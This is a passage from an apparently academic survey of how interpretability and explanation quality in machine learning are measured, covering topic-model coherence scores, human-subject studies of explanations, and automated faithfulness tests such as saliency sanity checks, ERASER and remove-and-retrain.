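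$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)},$$

where $P(w_i)$ is the chance of finding the first word in a short stretch of text from some large reference collection, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ the chance of finding both. If each word turns up in 1 percent of stretches and they have no connection, both will turn up in 0.01 percent, and the score is 0. If both turn up in 0.1 percent, ten times as often as chance would predict, it is 0.33. If they only ever occur together, it is 1. A topic's score combines the scores of all pairs of its top words.

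Developers then stopped asking readers to evaluate their models. Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks and claimed better coherence than earlier models. None included a systematic human evaluation. About three quarters of the papers that used automated scores did not say which reference collection they had used, though the score depends on it. Lau's team had tested NPMI only on older kinds of model, some of which scored far lower than the new ones, so developers were using the score outside the range in which anyone had tested it.

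Hoyle and colleagues returned to human judgments, using at least fifteen readers for each topic. They compared an older model with two neural ones, using the intruder test and a three-point rating of how related the words were. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. It did better than the older model on the intruder test, but the older model did better on the ratings, and the differences were small.

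They also estimated how often an automated score would mislead someone choosing between models, by repeatedly drawing two sets of 50 topics and treating them as rival models. In 31 to 48 percent of the cases where NPMI differed significantly between the sets, depending on the test and the texts, readers' judgments showed no meaningful difference. Even the best automated score in its best setting was wrong in this way about a fifth of the time. NPMI did correlate with readers' judgments of individual topics, at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in most settings. Correlations of that size are enough to filter out some bad topics, but not to rank two good models.

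Obscure words explain some of the disagreement. The topic "inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr", made up of abbreviations from company reports, had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of 1.6 out of 3. A topic with words such as "city", "mayor", "state" and "new_york" had an NPMI of only 0.09, yet every reader found the intruder. Rare terms that always appear together get high NPMI scores whether or not readers know them. Readers knew the words in the winning neural model's topics about 70 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for the other two models.

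The readers were not a perfect standard either. Only 23 percent found the intruder in a topic containing "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", though the topic makes sense to anyone who knows that the *Times* prints property listings. Chang and colleagues had already adapted their test to general readers by removing proper nouns, because early participants needed too much encyclopaedic knowledge. But people who use topic models in their work usually know their documents well. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide whose sense of coherence matters before they can measure it. When Hoyle's team left out answers from people who didn't know the words, the neural model's results improved, but the automated scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

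This is a fairly clear case of epistemic iteration. Readers exposed a fault in held-out likelihood, researchers built an automated score from the readers' answers, and a later group of readers found faults in that score and in the test it was based on. It also shows how slow this process can be when nobody is checking, since developers relied on the automated scores for years while the models they were scoring changed.

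### Several ideas under one word

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that researchers were using "interpretable" to mean several different things, often without defining it. The number of parts in a model is much more relevant to some of these meanings than to others.

Model size comes closest to measuring what Lipton calls simulatability, which requires that a person can work through every calculation in the model in a reasonable time. Hase and Bansal later used the word less strictly, requiring only that people can predict the output. Size can be counted as the parts of the whole model or as the steps needed for a single case. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves is far too big to take in, but any single case requires only ten yes-or-no questions. A linear model with 1,024 inputs requires 1,024 multiplications for every case.

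Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A small model can lack it if its inputs are obscure, and making a model smaller can make it misleading. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Suppose vaccination protects people, but those at highest risk are the most likely to get vaccinated. A developer who drops the other three inputs to improve the model's size score could end up with a model in which vaccination appears to cause flu.

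Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether we can prove that it will settle on a single solution. Lipton considers linear models transparent in this sense but not deep networks, and the number of parts has little to do with it. Post-hoc explanation covers anything that tells people something useful about a model without showing how it works, such as a heat map or a list of similar past cases. Lipton thinks deep networks may be better suited to this kind of explanation, because they learn rich internal representations that researchers can visualise or put into words. Citing Chang and colleagues, Lipton also counts the top words of a topic as a post-hoc explanation.

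No model is interpretable simply because of its type. Lipton argues that a deep tree, an unwieldy list of rules or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has only 11 adjustable numbers, and a person with a calculator could work through it in a few minutes. They still might not be able to say what either hidden neuron stands for, in which case the network would be simulatable but not decomposable.

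Lipton doesn't replace size with a measure of any of the four ideas or offer a way to weigh them against each other, and he admits that a "reasonable" time is subjective. But his analysis makes it hard to defend a general claim such as "this model is more interpretable because it has fewer parts." Anyone making that claim has to specify which idea they mean, and the claim is safest when both models are of the same kind.

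Researchers still use size in roughly this restricted way. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 kinds of readable model on 216 datasets, which took more than 700,000 training runs. They measured size by sparsity for linear models and by tree size for trees, because no panel of readers could have judged that many models. They sorted the methods by Lipton's three kinds of transparency but did not try to rank different kinds of model by interpretability, since they knew of no consistent and objective way to do it.

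## Testing explanations on people, from 2017

A year after Lipton separated several ideas that researchers had been calling interpretability, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers use experiments on people to work out what the word means. They complained that most researchers had relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". Someone would declare that a type of model, such as a short list of rules, was interpretable, and then invent a way to find accurate models of that type. Nobody could say whether all short lists of rules were equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that works from a few typical examples.

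Doshi-Velez and Kim's working definition of interpretability is "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". "Understandable" is not much clearer than "interpretable", and they admit that they have no formal definition of an explanation. They are more informative about why people want explanations, which they say are needed when people can't write down everything they want from a system. A bank may want its loan model to be fair without being able to list every form of unfairness in advance, and an explanation gives someone a chance to notice a form that the bank forgot to test for. A machine that sorts letters by postcode doesn't need to explain itself, because its errors do little harm and people have used such machines for years.

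### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by how closely they resemble real use. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their actual work. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of the explanations while researchers count the correct diagnoses. The researchers should also measure how much explanations written by other people help the doctors, as a baseline.

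Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simpler task that keeps the essential features of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or work out how to change an input to change the output. The intruding-word test for topic models is an example. Such experiments cost less than experiments with doctors, and they suit general questions, such as which explanations people can follow in a hurry.

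In functionally grounded evaluation, a computer calculates a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of leaves on a decision tree, without any tests on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate after experiments on people have validated the proxy, though they also accept it when a method is at an early stage or when such experiments would be unethical. By this standard, Piltaver and colleagues' results justify counting leaves to compare small trees drawn in the same style, but developers had no comparable results to justify ranking neural topic models by NPMI.

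The simplified tasks also need to be validated, because people might do well on them and badly at the real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim list this as an open problem. Meanwhile, they ask researchers to match their claims to their tests, so anyone who claims that a method helps doctors should have tested it on doctors or on a closely related task.

### A matrix of tasks and methods

They also proposed a way to discover what interpretability consists of. Researchers would fill in a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well people did that task with that method. For example, one cell would record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30.

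A computer would then look for a few hidden factors that account for the whole table, much as a film service predicts ratings from a few hidden dimensions of taste. Each task gets a number for how much it needs each factor, and each method gets a number for how much of the factor it supplies. The cell for task $i$ and method $j$ should then be close to

$$M_{ij} \approx \sum_{k} u_{ik}\,v_{jk},$$

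where $u_{ik}$ is the task's need for factor $k$ and $v_{jk}$ is the method's supply of it. In this invented example, each cell shows how many percentage points an explanation adds to people's correct decisions:

| Task | Short rules | Full formula | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing patients at the bedside | 13 | 5 | 11 |
| Removing abusive posts | 9 | 5 | not tested |
| Auditing loans for discrimination | 3 | 15 | 6 |

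Two factors reproduce all eight numbers. The needs are 3 and 1 for diagnosis, 2 and 1 for removing posts, and 0 and 3 for auditing. The supplies are 4 and 1 for short rules, 0 and 5 for the full formula, and 3 and 2 for past cases. Diagnosis with short rules then comes to 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13, and the untested cell, removing posts with past cases, should be 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. We might call the first factor speed and the second completeness. With so few cells, two factors could fit almost any numbers, so a real matrix would have to be much larger.

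Factoring the matrix would not show what each factor represented, and many sets of factors fit the same matrix equally well. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected researchers to guess why certain tasks share a factor and check the guess with cheaper experiments on simplified tasks. They suggested that tasks may differ in the user's time and expertise, and in whether the user wants to understand the whole model or a single decision. They also suggested that methods may differ in the number and kind of "cognitive chunks" in their explanations, the basic units that a reader has to take in.

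This plan explicitly lets data shape the concept. Researchers could start without agreeing on a definition of interpretability, because they don't need one to count correct diagnoses. If a single factor accounted for most of the matrix, it would make sense to talk about one scale of interpretability, but if it took eight, researchers would have good reason to drop the single word. The plan's main weakness is that people can do a task better for reasons other than understanding the model. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat maps, which help users without describing the model's reasoning, would earn high scores in the matrix.

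Nobody appears to have built the matrix. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) discusses the proposal but takes a different approach, in which designers find out what a task requires of an explanation before they choose an algorithm. Cost is probably the main obstacle, because every cell needs its own experiment with real users, and a matrix of 20 tasks and 20 methods would have 400 cells. Hase and Bansal ran 39 much cheaper tests on undergraduates to cover five methods and two kinds of data, and their margins of error were still about ten percentage points.

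### What slows readers down

Varying one candidate factor at a time takes far fewer resources, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this for explanations made of rules in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They invented a system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. A typical rule was that an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference.

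The team varied the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of items each line recommends from 2 to 5. In separate experiments they varied how often the same conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the rules introduced, such as a named combination of weather and mood. They estimated how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
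|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more recommended item per line | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

New concepts had a clear effect in both settings. After the team corrected for the number of tests, the effects of length were statistically significant in only one setting, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. A new concept took readers about five times as long as a new line, so counting every part equally would misjudge many explanations.

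Lage and colleagues expected that giving each concept a name and its own line would help. Instead, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the concept wherever it applied. Naming concepts added three lines on average, but at about a second per line, that would explain only a small part of the delay. Perhaps readers lost time searching for the definitions.

The results apply to people who can already follow rules of this kind. The team recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The team had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and it suspects this is why harder rules slowed them down instead of causing more errors. Participants also rated the slower rules as harder to use, but finishing quickly raised their hourly pay, which gave them another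 reason to dislike slow rules.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, went a step further and turned people's answers into a metric. They surveyed students, academics and members of online forums about mathematical formulas, and collected 334 responses with eight answers each. Half of the questions tested simulatability by asking for a formula's output or its graph. The other half tested decomposability by asking how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it stays within bounds. The team multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence and fitted

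$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{na} - 4.5\,n_c,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of variables, constants and operations, $n_o$ is the number of operations, $n_{na}$ is the number of operations other than ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and $n_c$ is the number of times one of these acts directly on another.

Virgolin and colleagues based their metric on what people could do with formulas. A sum of five variables has nine parts, four of them additions, and scores 75.3. The formula $\sin(\cos x)$ has only three parts but scores 66.2, because it applies one trigonometric function to another. A plain count of parts would rank the two formulas in the opposite order. They present the metric as an example of using data to discover which features make models interpretable.

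The researchers then had a search program look for formulas that fit data well and score highly on the metric. At the same level of trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, these formulas were at least as accurate as those from a search that minimised size. But the metric accounted for only about half of the variation in people's results, and its typical error was 26 percent. The search also considered formulas with up to 100 parts, while those in the survey can't have had more than 31. Outside the survey's range, formulas could score highly even if people found them baffling.

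Before fitting a model, the team also pooled the answers on simulatability and decomposability, assuming that both are equally good measures of interpretability. Lipton had separated the two, and scoring them separately could have shown whether the same features make both tasks hard.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treat interpretability as a latent property that researchers cannot set or observe directly. Researchers can change things that may influence it, such as the number of inputs, and observe things it may influence, such as how well people predict the model's output. The team concludes that people's behaviour, not the designer's opinion, should define what counts as interpretable.

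In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Participants saw either the model's weights or only the list of inputs. All participants could see the same eight facts about each apartment, and every version of the model gave the same price for almost all apartments. Any difference in behaviour must therefore have come from how the researchers presented the model.

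For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. As the team had expected, those who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed its predictions best. But they were no more likely to follow the model than people who saw the eight-input model without weights. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by copying the model's prediction.

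The team tested whether people could catch a mistake by including a fictional apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw the model's weights gave estimates closer to this price than people who did not. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The team then scaled the prices down to typical American levels and found the same result with 750 other people. The result was weaker for a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms. People who saw the weights estimated its price less accurately, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction.

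The later experiments suggest that people paid so much attention to the weights that they missed the odd apartment, even though seeing the large weight on bathrooms should have made it easier to work out why the price was too high. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who were shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the team added a note that pointed out unusual apartments, and the difference between people who saw the weights and people who did not almost disappeared.

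Too much detail also seems to have made people worse at predicting the model's output. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than the other groups combined, even though two of those groups saw no weights. The team looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments. The invented loan example, in which the bank's complete formula helped readers by only 6 points, may therefore somewhat overstate the benefit of showing the complete formula.

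Hase and Bansal tested how well people could predict a model's answers, and tried to rule out ways of doing so without understanding the model. Some explanations nearly state the model's answer, so the study tested people on examples other than the ones explained. If a model is usually right, people can also score well by giving the true answer, so the study used equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong. It also compared people's predictions with and without explanations on the same examples, which earlier studies had not done.

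Under these conditions, few explanations clearly helped. LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single input with a simple linear one, raised correct predictions by about 11 percentage points on a table of facts about people and their incomes, but by only 1 point on film reviews. Another method, which showed the most similar known example, raised correct predictions by about 10 points when people had to predict the effect of an edit. The 11- and 10-point gains were the only statistically significant results in 20 comparisons. One such result would be likely by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so it is hard to tell whether even these two gains are real.

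One failure shows how an accurate explanation can be useless for a prediction. The model rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the explanation, produced by a method called Anchor, was that the word "bittersweet" was enough to make that rating very likely. Participants then had to predict the model's rating of an edited review, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and some other words were changed. The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it did not help them.

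Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each explanation showed them why the system had reached its answer. These ratings did not predict how helpful the explanations were. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in correct predictions of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The range for the income data was almost the same, and both ranges are narrow enough to rule out a strong link.

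### Real decisions

People can ignore a model when making their own decisions, but not when their task is to predict its output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested whether this difference matters. They simulated an AI that classified meals from photographs by whether their fat content was above a given percentage, and was right three quarters of the time. One kind of explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four photographs of meals it classed as similar.

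In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They got 64 percent right whether the AI's explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, but they trusted the AI slightly more when it showed similar meals, and 62 percent preferred that version. In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Most of them saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation in turn, and this time 63 percent preferred the lists of ingredients. They also trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients.

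In the second experiment, people preferred explanations that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, they judged only 48 percent of meals correctly with those lists, compared with 63 percent when the explanations showed similar meals. When the AI was right, there was no significant difference. Both kinds of explanation raised overall accuracy to 74 percent, compared with 68 percent for people who saw only recommendations and 46 percent for people without the AI. But the AI alone would have scored about the same as people who saw explanations.

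Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists tiring to check and accepted the AI's advice instead. In a small follow-up, they asked 11 people to talk through their reasoning while making the same decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. This fits the suspicion, because having to talk may have made participants think harder about the explanations.

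The paper's title makes the case against prediction tasks sound stronger than it is. People's preferences reversed between the two experiments, but their performance did not. They did equally well with both explanation formats on the prediction task, and a difference appeared only when they had to decide whether to overrule a mistaken AI. The study also covers only those two formats, on a subject where mistakes had no consequences for the participants. Even so, the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so it is risky to assume that the explanation that works best on a simplified task will also work best on a real one.

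### Questionnaires

Many researchers ask people what they think of an explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two things that such questions might measure, goodness and satisfaction. Goodness covers qualities of the explanation itself, such as clarity and precision, which independent researchers can judge from a checklist. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after working with it. A clear explanation may not satisfy a user who needed to know something else.

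The team developed a satisfaction scale from statements such as "This explanation of how the [software] works is satisfying." It asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers on explainable AI which statements were relevant, and found that answers to the statements agreed well with one another. It then had eight students and junior researchers rate explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged about 43 points and bad ones 30, a difference just short of statistical significance.

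Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their evidence is thin. They had only eight raters, and they made the bad explanations sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements. Raters may have reacted to the poor writing without noticing the errors. A more demanding test would use an explanation like the bank's false paragraph, which reads well but misleads people about the model.

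They recommend measuring satisfaction alongside users' understanding, trust and performance, partly because one can be a poor predictor of another. In older research they cite, people could control a simulated factory well with a limited or even mistaken idea of how it worked. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, and asking them to explain one can correct this.

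*Metrics for Explainable AI* also separates a measure from the threshold that people use to make a decision with it. A surgeon's success rate is a measure, but the acceptable rate depends on the operation. A rate of 90 percent would be poor for carpal tunnel surgery and extraordinary for spinal surgery. Hoffman and colleagues call such a threshold a "metric", a narrower meaning than usual, and write that "metrics come from policy". In the loan example, the bank or its regulator would have to decide whether it is enough for the short reply to let customers predict 78 percent of decisions.

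The overlapping ratings in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* show why it is risky to interpret each questionnaire scale separately. In the study, 166 people compared two explanations of why a system had labelled a product review as fake or genuine. One explanation highlighted words in the review, and the other gave reasons in plain language. Participants compared them on understandability, satisfaction, trust, help with the decision, persuasiveness and mental effort.

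The first five scales lacked discriminant validity, correlating with one another at 0.87 to 0.99 after the researchers allowed for random error in the answers. Satisfaction and understandability, which correlated at 0.99, were practically the same measurement. Only mental effort correlated weakly with the other scales, at 0.21 to 0.35. Part of the overlap may come from the format. Participants said which of two explanations was better on each scale, and someone with a strong overall favourite could have chosen it every time. Researchers would need separate ratings of each explanation to find out how much the format contributed.

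People strongly preferred the plain-language reasons on all six scales. But the study did not count how many of their own judgments were correct, and their rating of "help with the decision" was also an opinion. The researchers based these explanations on the cues people use to judge reviews and did not try to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. The high ratings therefore show that the explanations matched how people think about fake reviews, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

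### Where the measures agree and where they split

Measures based on people's responses agree most closely on effort. Lage and colleagues found that ratings of difficulty mostly followed response times, and people in the fake-review study rated only effort separately from the other qualities. Together, these results roughly fit the pattern that Campbell and Fiske looked for in a sound measure, though they come from different people judging different explanations. People also tend to respond faster and predict better with small models. Within one format, the experiments mostly support the old preference for fewer parts, provided that a new concept counts for more than an extra line.

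Participants who saw a simple model's weights were best at predicting its output, but seeing the weights also made people worse at rejecting an absurd price it gave for a one-bedroom apartment. This happened in two large experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. To predict a linear model, people only need to apply its weights, but to catch its mistake they have to notice something the model ignores.

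It seems better to treat predicting a model and catching its mistakes as separate abilities and report a score for each. Defining interpretability as only the ability to predict a model would be consistent, but it would give up much of the reason for wanting interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought people needed explanations because developers can't specify everything in advance, and an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms is a small example of what developers leave out. Neither score would depend on the model alone, since a one-line note about unusual apartments changed how well people caught the mistake.

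Preferences are harder to interpret than either ability, because people's favourite explanation changed with their task. Product designers can still learn from preferences whether people are likely to use an explanation at all.

Most of these experiments also don't test faithfulness. Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, and Buçinca and colleagues simulated their AI, so neither study had a trained model that an explanation could misdescribe. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the model's actual weights. With a large neural network, researchers can't assume that an explanation is accurate.

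## Scoring faithfulness without people, from 2018

A false explanation of a large network is easy to miss. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. From about 2018, researchers increasingly asked whether explanations accurately described the model, and looked for ways to test this by computer.

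### Randomising the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, marking the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. People had often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared some maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. The edge detector has no access to the classifier, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. This was good reason to worry that a map could look sensible without reflecting the classifier's decision.

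Their main test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. The network can recognise a bird only because of its weights, so an explanation of how it does this should change a great deal once they are replaced. The team randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original.

Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test. Grad-CAM, which does something similar at a late layer and produces a coarser map, also passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, failed because its maps did not change however many layers the team randomised. A combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM failed in the same way.

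Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. Both multiply gradients by values taken from the picture, so the picture remains visible in their maps. A viewer could still make out the bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. But someone looking only at which pixels were bright would have missed that many scores had changed sign, and that their correlation with the original scores had fallen to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

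In a second test, the team shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

These tests can only rule methods out, since a program that turned the weights into arbitrary patterns of dots would pass both. A small change in a map is also hard to interpret, because the random network has the same layout as the trained one, and Adebayo and colleagues note that layout alone affects what a network represents. But a map that doesn't change at all can't help anyone find a fault in the weights. Researchers later used randomised networks in a similar way to check automated scores for descriptions of neurons.

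### What a test of faithfulness assumes

Researchers had to decide what faithfulness requires before they could grade explanations rather than just reject the worst. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg separated faithfulness from plausibility. They rejected both people's ratings and comparisons with the evidence people consider correct as tests of faithfulness, because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes too. If a model rates a review as positive because it contains a famous director's name, a faithful explanation has to include the name, even though no person would mark it as evidence.

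They found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, none of which is reliable. The first is that two models give the same outputs only if they reason in the same way, which the earlier example of postcodes and income contradicts. The second is that a model makes similar decisions about similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The phrase "not bad" is a counterexample to independence, because "not" reverses the effect of "bad".

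Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it was unproductive to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Every explanation leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. They asked for measures of how faithful a method is, which might show that it is faithful enough for one task or kind of input but not for another.

### Deleting words

Deletion-based scores measure faithfulness without people. If a word mattered to the model, deleting it should change the output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark built around this idea. It uses seven collections of text, including film reviews and reports of medical trials, in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer. The benchmark measures how well a model's explanations match those passages, and separately measures faithfulness with two scores.

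Suppose an explanation picks out a set of words $r$ from a text $x$, and $f$ is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone}).$$

High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence when the chosen words are removed. Low sufficiency means that the chosen words alone are almost enough to maintain its confidence, so a lower sufficiency score is better, despite its name.

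In this invented example, a model is 95 percent confident that the four-word review "Superb and moving film" is positive. An explanation picks out "superb". Without that word the model is still 85 percent confident, so comprehensiveness is only 0.10. With "superb" alone it is 90 percent confident, so sufficiency is 0.05, where lower is better. The word is nearly enough to produce the model's answer but is hardly needed, because "moving" also indicates a positive review. If the explanation picks out both words, comprehensiveness rises to 0.45 and sufficiency falls to 0.

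These results depend on how many words the explanation is allowed to pick. Many methods rank all the words instead, and Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use versions of the scores that average over every possible cut-off. For a text of $L$ words,

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } l \text{ words})\right],$$

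$$\sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(\text{the top } l \text{ words alone})\right],$$

where $\kappa$ is comprehensiveness and $\sigma$ is sufficiency. If an explanation ranks the words in the order "superb", "moving", "film", "and", the model has to rate these texts:

| Top words | Text without them | Confidence | Text with only them | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Superb and moving film | 0.95 | (empty) | 0.50 |
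| 1 | and moving film | 0.85 | Superb | 0.90 |
| 2 | and film | 0.50 | Superb moving | 0.95 |
| 3 | and | 0.50 | Superb moving film | 0.95 |
| 4 | (empty) | 0.50 | Superb and moving film | 0.95 |

Removing the top words lowers the model's confidence by 0, 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45, an average comprehensiveness of 0.29. Keeping only the top words lowers it by 0.45, 0.05, 0, 0 and 0, an average sufficiency of 0.10. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a combined score of 0.19. Reversing the explanation's word ranking would swap the two averages and give a combined score of −0.19.

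### Unnatural inputs and retraining

The model learned from ordinary reviews, so its response to a fragment like "and film" may have little to do with how it handles real ones. Its confidence might fall because an important word is missing or because the text is strange.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, it got 0.5 percent right. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way got 63.53 percent right. Most of the information the task required was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because the damaged photographs were unfamiliar.

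They proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers delete the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, train a new network from scratch, and measure how much accuracy falls. A bigger fall means a better explanation. The team tested this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them useful, by ranking the useless inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining it held steady until the team began removing useful inputs.

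Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse on photographs than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that make 15 maps from slightly noisy copies of the picture did much better. One averages the squared scores, and the other calculates how much the scores vary.

Retraining produces a different network from the one that needed explaining, a limitation Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the original network recognises a bird by its beak, and an accurate map marks the beak. A network retrained on pictures without beaks may learn to use the tail, so accuracy hardly falls and the accurate map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues partly address this by deleting more and more of the image and looking for the point at which accuracy drops.

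The shape of the deleted area also matters. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs and retrained. The new network was 71 percent accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28 percent accurate when they formed a single rectangle in a random position. By this benchmark, the rectangle is a far better explanation, even though neither choice depends on the model.

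They then blurred the maps from real explanation methods before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. In symbols,

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \leq I(Z; A \mid X),$$

where $A$ is the original map, $\tilde{A}$ is the blurred one, $X$ is the picture, $Z$ stands for the model and the explanation method, and $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Blurring nevertheless improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another way of smoothing the maps improved it in 74.

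This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because blurring may remove random noise from a map and so rank the pixels better, even though it adds no information. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because it contains no signal to uncover. It also casts some doubt on the two successful methods in the earlier study, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture.

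### Scores that disagree

Researchers can also check whether a faithfulness score is consistent, as psychologists do with personality tests. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They scored four kinds of saliency map and, for comparison, the output of an edge detector.

The team first deleted the highest-ranked pixels, which should make confidence fall quickly if a map is good. Either gradient-times-input or SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to share out credit among the inputs, did best. Which one depended on whether the team replaced deleted pixels with an average colour or with random colours. The team then started with the lowest-ranked pixels, which should make confidence fall slowly if a map is good. The order of the methods reversed, with the edge detector and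 deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient-times-input coming last.

The scores were also inconsistent from one photograph to the next. The most consistent score reached 0.48 on a scale where 1 means a score ranks the methods in the same order for every photograph and 0 means the order is random. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Another score deletes one pixel at a time and checks whether the size of each effect matches the map. Its correlation with the score that starts from the highest-ranked pixels was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the method. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, these measures lack convergent validity.

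Negative scores explain some of the disagreement. SHAP and gradient-times-input give them to pixels that count against the network's answer, so deleting pixels from the lowest rank up removes this contrary evidence first. But the network was already more than 99 percent confident about 59 percent of the photographs, so its confidence in those could hardly rise. On the 1,600 photographs where its confidence was 80 percent or less, both methods beat random deletion. The two ways of deleting pixels therefore seem to measure partly different things. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network, and they claim to prove only that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

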